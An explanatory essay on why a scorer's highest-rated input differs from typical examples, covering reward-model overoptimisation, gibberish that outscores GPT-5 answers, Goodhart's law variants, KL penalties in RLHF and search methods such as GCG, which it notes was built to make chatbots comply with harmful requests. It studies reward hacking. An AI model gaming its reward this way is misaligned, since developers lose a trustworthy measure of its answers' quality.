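# When a model's highest-rated example of a concept differs from typical examples

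## What is a maximal example, and how does it differ from a typical one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 100 reward models, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with an average of 84.1. Most of that benchmark consists of picking the one correct answer out of four, where guessing would score 25%. The same model gave an average score of 17.48 to answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to a separate set of 100 prompts. It gave 43.78 to jumbles of code fragments and scraps of several languages, which *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found by searching for high scores.

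These results are compatible because the benchmark measures how the model ranks the kind of answers language models ordinarily write, while the search looks for whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike those answers.

Here, a *scorer* is any model that maps an input to a number meant to measure how well the input fits a concept, such as "good answer", "harmful text" or "face". A *typical example* is the kind of input that people, or the training data, ordinarily supply for the concept. For "good answer", that would be a competent reply to a real question.

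A *maximal example* is the input that gets the scorer's highest score. For all but very short texts, nobody can be sure of having found it. Llama 3, a family of language models on which many reward models are built, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words, word fragments and symbols). There are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 tokens, the length that Zhang and colleagues allowed, and no search will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The term therefore also covers the highest-scoring input a search has found. The true maximum may score higher and look quite different.

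The *gap* is the difference, as people judge it, between a scorer's maximal example and typical examples of the same concept. The definition relies on human judgment because an answer can be atypical by being brilliant, and nobody would mind a reward model that ranked brilliant answers highest. The Skywork case is troubling because a reader would not count the highest-scoring strings as answers at all. People can see this at a glance when the string is gibberish, but when the maximal example is readable, judging it can be harder than finding it.

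### Three requests that sound alike

Suppose someone has trained two networks using photographs of faces. One, a generator, produces new images resembling the photographs. The other, a detector, takes any image and returns the probability that it shows a face. The request "Show me what a face looks like to the machine" could then mean at least three things.

One way to get an example of a face from an image generator is to draw a sample by running the generator on fresh random numbers. A good generator returns a face much like those in its training photographs, with a particular age, lighting and stray hair. Samples are therefore typical examples almost by construction.

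It could also mean finding the most probable member, the one image to which the generator assigns the highest probability. That image isn't necessarily the most ordinary face. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^22. Any one sequence with 60 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that the total is usually close to 60 heads.

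Something similar happens with images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for high-likelihood images in diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They found blurred pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary sampling in practice never produced images with such high likelihood. For a model trained on face photographs, blurring a photograph always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further, because each specific detail is improbable and a blurred image contains very few of them. Across photographs blurred to different strengths, likelihood rose as the information in the picture fell, with a correlation of 97%.

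Finally, the request could mean finding the image with the highest score. This leaves the generator out altogether. One searches over all possible images, including ones that no camera has ever taken, for the image that the detector rates as most certainly a face. Bayes' rule shows how this differs from the most probable member:

log p(image | face) = log p(face | image) + log p(image) − log p(face)

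A generator of faces models p(image | face), the probability of an image among faces. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(face | image) × p(image) / p(face). The detector supplies only p(face | image). The term p(image) is how common the image is overall, and p(face) is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image is chosen. A search for the most probable face image therefore has to weigh the detector's score against the image's rarity, whereas a search for the highest score ignores rarity and can select an image that would never occur in the world.

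The difference also appears in text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Many of the most probable first tokens from fine-tuned language models were common openers such as "The" and "A". When a reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, words like "love" and "wonder" ranked highest. According to the paper, a different wording of the question might have brought the lists closer together. Both lists are valid, but the first ranks tokens by probability and the second by their score as answers. People do confuse the two kinds of ranking. In a 2022 online exchange about whether AI can learn human values, some participants had a generator's faces in mind and others the image that a face detector would score highest.

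### History: images made to suit a classifier

Computer vision researchers were computing inputs to suit a trained network by 2009, and some early results showed little difference between these and typical examples. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes two checks on an artificial neuron that responded to faces. The first found the 48 test images that activated the neuron most strongly, and the second computed the image that would activate it most, under a cap on the image's overall magnitude. Both checks pointed to faces. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune got a very different result from image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They repeatedly mutated images at random and kept whichever version scored higher. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced patterns that no person would read as digits but that a digit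 classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, images built from smooth, repeating shapes reached a median confidence of 88.11%, about the same as real photographs, while images evolved pixel by pixel reached 21.59%. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the images often showed only a distinguishing mark of the category, such as red stitching on a white ground for "baseball". They suggested that a generative model might detect such "fooling images" by their low p(image), the probability it assigns to an image. Later work casts doubt on this. Karczewski and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models gave higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to the training data itself.

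Google engineers made such images famous in 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from random noise and adjusted it step by step towards "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like a photograph's, with correlated neighbouring pixels. Their dumbbells came out with a muscular arm attached, and they guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without one. They soon released the code as DeepDream, which grew into a small art movement, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The technique's more lasting use was to inspect networks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) orders the available methods by how tightly they constrain the image. With no constraint, the search ends in high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly. At the other extreme, the researcher picks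 out the highest-scoring real photographs. These are always realistic but can mislead, because a real photograph contains many things that only happen to accompany whatever the network detects. The same scorer therefore yields quite different "best" images depending on the search method, which makes it hard to infer a network's concept from its maximal example.

### How reward models and safety classifiers get their numbers

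A reward model (some authors call it a preference model) learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, following guidelines that the developer has written. Sometimes another language model does the choosing. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one request, then

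P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, people are expected to choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, they are expected to choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means reducing the average of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all the pairs. This quantity is 2.13 for a pair in which the rejected answer leads by two points and 0.13 for one in which the chosen answer leads by two, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

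The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave each predicted choice unchanged, so a score of 17.48 means little on its own, and the scores of two reward models are not comparable. Scores also have no upper limit. Taken literally, the gibberish's 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. No set of human comparisons could support that figure. The network produces it by applying a rule it fitted to ordinary answers to strings of a kind that people never compared. Researchers call such inputs *out of distribution*, meaning that they are unlike the model's training data.

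Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. In one common version, which Zhang and colleagues also used for their search, the algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score for that request's answers, and divides by their standard deviation. The process then repeats with new requests. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, draw N answers to a request, and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling.

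Either way, the reward model's scores now determine which answers are produced, instead of only ranking them. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search or a training process selects for a high score. Best-of-2 applies very little, and a long training run can apply a great deal. A policy begins by writing typical answers, and pressure moves it towards the maximal example, whether that example is good or bad.

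Developers usually hold it back with a penalty on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = the average, over outputs x drawn from p, of log p(x) − log q(x)

Here p is the current policy and q is the starting model. If they agree on everything, the divergence is zero. If the starting model gave each of two answers half the time and the policy now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9. The divergence doesn't measure quality, so a policy that has learned to write better can have the same divergence as one that has learned to write nonsense.

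With the penalty, training maximises the average of r(answer) minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer picks the number β. One can work out which policy does best on that combined target. It gives each answer a probability proportional to q(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β), or in logarithms:

log p(answer) = log q(answer) + r(answer)/β − a constant

This formula has the same form as the one for faces. The starting model's log q(answer) corresponds to log p(image) and penalizes strings that nobody would ordinarily write, while the reward corresponds to the detector's score. A large β keeps the policy close to typical answers. As β shrinks, the reward counts for more, and at zero only the reward counts. Setting β therefore means deciding how much to trust the reward model's scores on answers outside its training data.

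A *safety classifier* is a scorer that estimates whether a text is harmful or breaks a provider's rules. The provider typically blocks the text or sends it for review if the estimate passes some threshold. Like the image classifiers of the previous decade, a safety classifier commonly computes a logit for each category, an unbounded number that one can read as the evidence for that category. It then converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function for a yes-or-no question and a related function, softmax, when only one of several categories can apply.

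Whether a classifier returns 0.99 or 0.9999 makes no difference when blocking a text, but it matters when searching for a maximal example. Those probabilities correspond to logits of about 4.6 and 9.2, and probabilities near 1 are so close together that very different texts can seem to tie for first place. Whether the search maximizes the probability or the logit also affects which texts it finds. According to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise a category's softmax probability is often to make the other categories unlikely. A text could therefore score highest for "harmful" mainly because it lacks any sign of harmlessness, even if it contains little that a person would call harmful.

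## Why is the highest-scoring input so often an unusual one?

There are at least four reasons, and the first two would apply even to a scorer that had learned its task perfectly. A classifier's score measures how far an input differs from another class, and it can keep rising long after the input has stopped resembling its own class. The most probable item in a large collection can be unlike nearly everything else in it. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score, even if those errors are random. Finally, training constrains a scorer's behaviour only near the training data, so the scorer can be badly wrong elsewhere and still pass every ordinary test.

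### Telling two classes apart is not describing either

Suppose that measurements from class A follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred at +m, and measurements from class B follow one centred at −m. Both have a variance of 1, and the classes are equally common. An ideal classifier knows all this and applies Bayes' rule. For a measurement x, the log-odds (the logarithm of how many times more probable A is than B) are

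log-odds = −(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2 = 2mx

The squared terms cancel, so the log-odds form a straight line that rises without limit. When m = 2, an average member of A, at x = 2, gets log-odds of 8, or a 99.97% probability of belonging to A. A measurement of 10 gets log-odds of 40, so the probability of B is only about 4 in 10^18. Yet members of A almost never measure 10, because their density there is about 10^−14 of its value at the centre.

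If the measurement must come from A or B, then A is overwhelmingly more likely, so the classifier's output is correct. But the log-odds don't measure how good an example of A the input is.

Assuming that every input comes from one of the two classes is also risky. Suppose one input in a million comes from neither, and these strays follow a much wider normal distribution, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A measurement of 10 is then about ten million times more likely to be a stray than a member of A. But the classifier's score doesn't reflect this, because the classifier was built to distinguish only the two classes.

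Whether the highest-scoring example is typical depends partly on what the scorer learned to distinguish the class from. If a classifier separates A from the strays instead of from B, its log-odds peak at x = 2/(1 − 1/100), or about 2.02, close to the average member of A. This matters for reward models because the two answers in a comparison are usually both fluent replies to the request. Fluency is then a weak predictor of which one people chose, so building it into the score would do little to reduce the training loss.

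With several measurements per input, x and m become vectors and the log-odds become 2m·x, which depends only on where the input lies along the line joining the two centres. The input can be unusual in every other respect without lowering its score. The evolved images from the previous section fit this pattern, since an image could score highly for "baseball" if it had red stitching but no ball.

### The most probable item can be atypical

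The probability a language model gives a text can also serve as a score. For the biased coin from the previous section (60% heads, 100 tosses), the all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any one sequence with 60 heads, yet 97% of trials produce between 50 and 70 heads.

In information theory, the information content of an outcome with probability p is −log p, which measures how surprising the outcome is. The average information content for the 100 tosses, called the entropy, is 67.3 (with natural logarithms). Nearly all sequences that occur have an information content near 67, while the all-heads sequence has only 51.1. *Bayesian inference* (2024) shows the same pattern for continuous quantities, using 100,000 draws from a 30-dimensional normal distribution. The density is highest at the centre, but the draws cluster around 5.4 standard deviations away from it. Neither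 example involves learning, so the pattern cannot be due to a learning error.

The best-known case in text comes from machine translation. A translation model produces one token at a time, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends the sentence. Developers usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations in parallel and drops the rest. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, which beam search can miss. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one found so far, the search can drop it because no continuation of it can be more probable.

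An exact search for the most probable translation of 2,169 English sentences, using an English–German model, returned the empty string (only the end mark) for 51.8% of them. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the result was almost always empty. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3 and the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search scored higher because it failed to find the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Three other models gave the empty string the highest probability for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

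The problem was mostly length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring ones were still far too short. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 versus 37.0) on the 48.3% of sentences they used for that test.

They read the empty strings as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on searching for the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models for six language directions. On sentences like those in training, the empty string appeared for only 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences, depending on the direction, and when it did, it appeared about once in the 1,000 translations. The random translations also resembled human ones in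 length and word use more closely than beam search's output did. Both results support the model as a description of the whole range of translations. On average, though, a single random translation was worse than the beam search translation, sometimes by a wide margin.

There were also faults in training, and *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) identifies two. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability. In the paper's German–English model, it lowered the average log-probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51. Over a 20-word translation, that is a fall from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty string's log-probability was −8.9 without smoothing and −9.4 with it, so smoothing alone was enough to make the empty string score higher than the translation. The other fault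 is that every sentence ends with the same mark, which is so common that the model gives it some probability even at the start of a translation. When the researchers used a different end mark for each length, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to about 2% in both directions between English and German. The translations were still short, at 74% and 86% of the proper length.

Even a perfectly trained model can rate an unusual output highest. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper for which there are 2^100 equally good abstracts. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten junk outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2^100 and each junk output a probability of ε/10. Junk is the most probable output once ε exceeds about 8 × 10^−30, although at that level random draws would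 practically never produce it. The threshold is higher when there are fewer good outputs. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the ten junk outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data.

They also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, with 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, and most of the others were requests for a fact with a single answer, as expected from the argument. For two versions of the model with further training on instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. But contamination can't explain everything, because Shi and colleagues had removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German data, and their models still rated empty translations highly.

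The highest-scoring input can also be unusually good. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, a model perfectly learns a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. The most probable single story has no mistakes, even though the average story the model generates has ten and only about one in 38,000 has none.

Readers seem to like text of ordinary probability. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, collected ratings of English stories and news summaries, some written by people and others generated by language models in various ways. The best-rated texts had an information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated were often much too predictable. The models were small by current standards, but *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) reports that in open-ended writing,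 newer models still often fall into repetitive loops or bland, generic wording.

### Selecting for a high score also selects for error

Suppose 1,000 answers differ in value, and each answer's score is its value plus an unrelated random error. Value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of the 1,000 averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Because value and error contribute equally to the spread, each makes up half of any given score on average. The highest-scoring answer is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, while the most valuable answer is worth about 3.2.

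More generally, if σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of value and error, then

expected value of an answer with score s = s × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

If the error's standard deviation is twice the value's, value makes up only a fifth of the winning score, and the winner's value is about 1.45.

This scorer is unbiased, so its errors average out over the batch. They do harm only because the answer with the highest score probably has a large positive error. Some such error is unavoidable when a scorer learns from a limited number of noisy human judgements. Anyone who knows the formula can halve every score to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, but halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the same answer wins.

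The same pattern appears whenever two quantities have a strong but imperfect correlation. Gregory Lewis named it in an online essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of taller American men are not in the league. Lewis points out that a scatter plot of two such quantities forms a rough ellipse, and the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. If the correlation is ρ and both quantities are measured in standard deviations, the rightmost point of the ellipse is only ρ times as high as the highest point. In the example above, ρ is 0.71, and 0.71 × 3.24 gives the winner's value of 2.3. Ethical theories that agree about everyday cases may disagree about extreme ones for a similar reason.

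This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, as with the 1,000 answers. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

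*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If informative answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with other aims exploits the measure.

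Garrabrant noted in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), that if regressional Goodhart is the only problem, the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice available. This can fail when a few errors are enormous, because the highest score may then come from a large error rather than a good answer.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example. Suppose value is still standard normal, but the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x ≥ 1). The table compares the average value of high-scoring answers under this error and under the earlier normal error.

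| Answers scoring above | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A score above 20 requires either an error that occurs about once in 16,000 answers or a value that is far rarer than that. The cause is almost always the error, which is unrelated to the answer's value, so the average value of these answers returns to that of an answer picked at random.

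Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Let the score be V + X, where the value V and the error X are independent. Suppose that V has a finite mean, that V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's, and that X is subexponential. This last condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means roughly that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them is nearly always responsible for it. Then

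E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

They also proved the opposite result for light-tailed errors. If the error's tail falls off as fast as a normal distribution's, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected answers grows without limit as t rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same sum of goal and error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They found that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so selecting harder makes the result worse.

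The KL penalty used in training, which discourages a policy from moving away from its starting point, may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward M, however large, and any ε above zero, however small, there is a policy whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the starting model is below ε.

Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, an answer has a 5 in 10 billion chance of an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.5% of the time gains 7.5 points of average reward with a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, it needs only five per million answers for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00014.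 If value is light-tailed, a divergence this close to zero also means average value has barely changed.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may well not find them. A fixed upper limit on the reward would also rule them out. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked whether the rewards from two open reward models had heavy tails. The rewards from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by a chat model, though its rewards for random token strings were harder to interpret. The researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. They estimated that a policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward while adding 13.35 to the KL divergence. That is very little reward for so much divergence, although a stronger search might have found better strings.

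The reassuring theorem requires the error to be independent of value as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured earlier. They describe a scorer that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling answers, those with values between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so the average value of the selected answers never rises above 1, however high the threshold. The effect of selecting for high scores therefore depends on which answers the errors fall on, as well as on their overall spread.

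The heavy-tail result assumes independence because its purpose was to study regressional Goodhart, according to the authors' comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the result. Others had already shown that a goal can suffer when it competes with the measure for the same resources. The new result was that a goal can gain nothing from selection even without that conflict.

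### Training does not constrain scores far from the data

So far, we have assumed that a scorer's errors are unrelated to how familiar an input is. In practice, a scorer is likely to be less accurate on inputs unlike its training data, and a search for high scores can include those inputs.

Suppose an answer's true quality is x − 0.05x², where x is the amount of detail it contains. More detail improves the answer up to x = 10, where quality peaks at 5, and makes it worse after that. If every training example has x between 0 and 2, the curve is nearly straight over that range, and the best-fitting line, about 0.9x + 0.03, is never off by more than 0.034. The line would therefore do very well in a test on similar answers. But a search for the highest-scoring answer with x up to 40 would return x = 40, where the line gives a score of 36 and the true quality is −40.

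A reward model has the same weakness on a much larger scale, because only the answers in its training comparisons enter the loss directly. Many different functions fit those comparisons about equally well but can give very different scores to a jumble of code fragments. Which function the model learns depends on the network's design and the details of training. The wrong scores are an error in learning, but fitting the same data more closely may not remove it, and a benchmark built from ordinary answers will not detect it.

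This is extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the scorer has learned a simplification, such as the straight line above, that works well enough on the observed cases. In the second, the relationship itself changes. Their example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower region would give wrong answers higher up.

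Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example from basketball. Height usually helps a player, but the pituitary disorder that made Robert Wadlow the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, also disabled him, and he needed leg braces to walk.

The post also gives a mathematical example in which the scorer learns nothing false about ordinary cases. Suppose x and y follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, except that only points within a distance of 5 from the centre are possible, and we select for high x. Around x = 3, the correlation alone predicts a y of about 2.4, and the boundary allows anything up to 4. Around x = 4.9, the correlation predicts 3.9, but the boundary allows no more than 1. At x = 5, y must be 0. Moderate selection for x therefore raises y, but extreme selection brings it back down. The same could happen in text if an answer has a limited length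 and every sentence that raises the score replaces one that would have helped the reader.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once selection leaves the familiar range. Best-of-N sampling with a small N chooses among answers the policy would ordinarily write, so the likely problem is an overrated but recognisable answer. An unrestricted search over token strings can return almost any string. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers came from such a search, and it looks like a case of extremal Goodhart, since people had not compared anything like it.

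The two problems also call for different checks. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that a second scorer will give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value if its errors are independent of the first's. This works well against random error, but two scorers trained on the same comparisons may extrapolate in the same direction and both give a high score to the same nonsensical input.

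## How are maximal texts found, and how far does the search shape them?

An unrestricted search over text is easy to define but hard to carry out, because text can't be changed gradually the way an image can. With an image, a researcher can compute the score's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. Making a pixel slightly redder produces another valid image, usually with a slightly different score, and thousands of such steps add up. The smallest possible change to a text is to replace, add or remove a whole token, which can change the meaning of everything around it.

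A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, and one can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But nearly all of the space of possible embeddings is empty. The small version of GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions. A search that moves freely through this space will end at points that match no token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that rounding such a point to the nearest real token can leave a text with a low score.

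### Five ways to search

The simplest method avoids the problem by using only existing texts. It runs the scorer over a large collection and keeps the texts with the highest scores. The top-scoring text is the true maximum for that collection, but the collection may not contain the kind of text that would score highest. Still, one pass through the collection can find the top texts for thousands of scorers at once, while methods that construct new text need a separate search for each scorer.

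Exhaustive search also finds a true maximum, but it is practical only for very short texts. Scoring each of Llama 3's 128,000 or so tokens as a one-token answer is quick, and Christian and colleagues ranked whole vocabularies this way. But there are about 16 billion two-token answers and about 2 quadrillion three-token answers. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search for translations saves time by discarding beginnings that already score too low. That shortcut doesn't work here, because a reward model's score can go up or down with each token, so even a terrible beginning might lead to the highest score.

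For longer texts, a common choice is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements, and one gradient computation estimates the effect of them all. The estimates are rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so the algorithm uses them only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then tries a random selection from the shortlist, computes the actual score of each resulting text, keeps the best and repeats.

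GCG can in principle reach any string of the chosen length, but it often gets stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single replacement improves. For instance, if a useful word consists of two tokens, swapping in either one alone may lower the score even though swapping in both would raise it. GCG also needs access to the scorer's internals to compute gradients.

Best-of-N sampling needs only the scores, but it rarely finds text that the language model is unlikely to write. An answer that appears once in a million attempts has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples. The method therefore shows what happens when a developer uses the scorer as a filter, but reveals little about the scorer's true maximum.

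Reinforcement learning can go further, because each round changes the model that writes the next batch. If answers with an exclamation mark score slightly higher, they become more common, so the next batch includes some with several, which may score higher still. Training can reach strings that the starting model would practically never have written, such as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. But scores have to rise along the way, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears in a batch, so the result is again only the best text found, not necessarily the best possible.

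### Searching inside a language model

Researchers have used the same methods on the internal parts of language models. A neuron computes a number from the text, called its activation, which a search can use as a score. People know that a reward model is supposed to identify good answers, so they can check whether its highest-scoring answers are good. But nobody chose the concept a neuron scores, so people have to infer it from examples. If the highest-scoring examples are unrepresentative, people will probably infer the wrong concept, and they may not notice that these examples differ from typical ones.

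In a 2023 online post, Rumbelow and Watkins searched for prompts that made GPT-2 models as likely as possible to continue with a chosen word. They used gradients to adjust the prompts' embeddings while keeping them close to real tokens. Different random starting points led to different prompts, so they ran the search many times and counted which tokens recurred. They compared the method to generating images for a classifier. If the image that scores highest on a goldfish detector shows only water, the developer knows that the detector has learned the fish's surroundings instead of the fish.

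The post is better known for the odd tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding while examining clusters of embeddings. OpenAI's GPT-3 models often could not repeat these tokens when asked. Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary and classed about 133 tokens as "truly weird". A search over all tokens can use such strings, even though people would rarely type them.

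Thompson and colleagues wanted prompts that people could read, so they extended GCG with a measure of fluency. If f(t) is the activation for a prompt t, their search maximises

f(t) − λ × (average information content per token of t)

A language model computes the second term, which is low for ordinary text and high for jumbled text. The formula makes the same trade-off as the penalty in RLHF, with λ controlling how much activation the search gives up for fluency. No single λ suits every neuron, so the algorithm, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt and selects the best of the 256 for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to help escape local optima.

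One test searched for 12-token prompts after which the language model Pythia-12B would most strongly predict "dog". The score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive score means that "dog" is the most probable next token. The table shows three of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average information content. A typical 12-token passage from the Pile, a large collection of text, has a perplexity of about 40, and a passage one standard deviation above average in information content has a perplexity of about 121.

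| Prompt | Score for "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 91 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 208 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 18,840 |

The best prompt depends on how fluent the researcher requires it to be. Thompson and colleagues also excluded any prompt containing "dog", because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. This rule probably changed which prompt scored highest.

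Requiring fluent text lowers the highest activation found more for some neurons than for others. For one neuron in Pythia's second layer, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 had an activation of 2.59, compared with 6.71 for a jumble of word fragments. For one in layer 17, the figures were 3.03 and 3.62, and the fluent prompt began "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV".

The search's results also depend on chance. When the researchers ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have reached less than a quarter of the highest activation found. With these settings, each run tests about 77,000 of the more than 10^56 possible prompts.

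This neuron responded to phrases that introduce an example. Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained one, including the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Below 5, many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron. The search also found combinations such as "ie for example", which raised the activation further, although a writer would normally use only one of the two phrases. EPO's prompts that were about as fluent as ordinary text had activations 1 to 1.5 points higher than any the researchers found in 500 million tokens of the Pile. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the prompts with the highest activations had no clear theme.

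### When the top examples suggest the wrong concept

As with photographs, the top examples from real text can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at which ones scored highest for a given neuron.

The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of particular songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with the date of an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear idea of what the neuron detected, but that idea would have depended on the collection.

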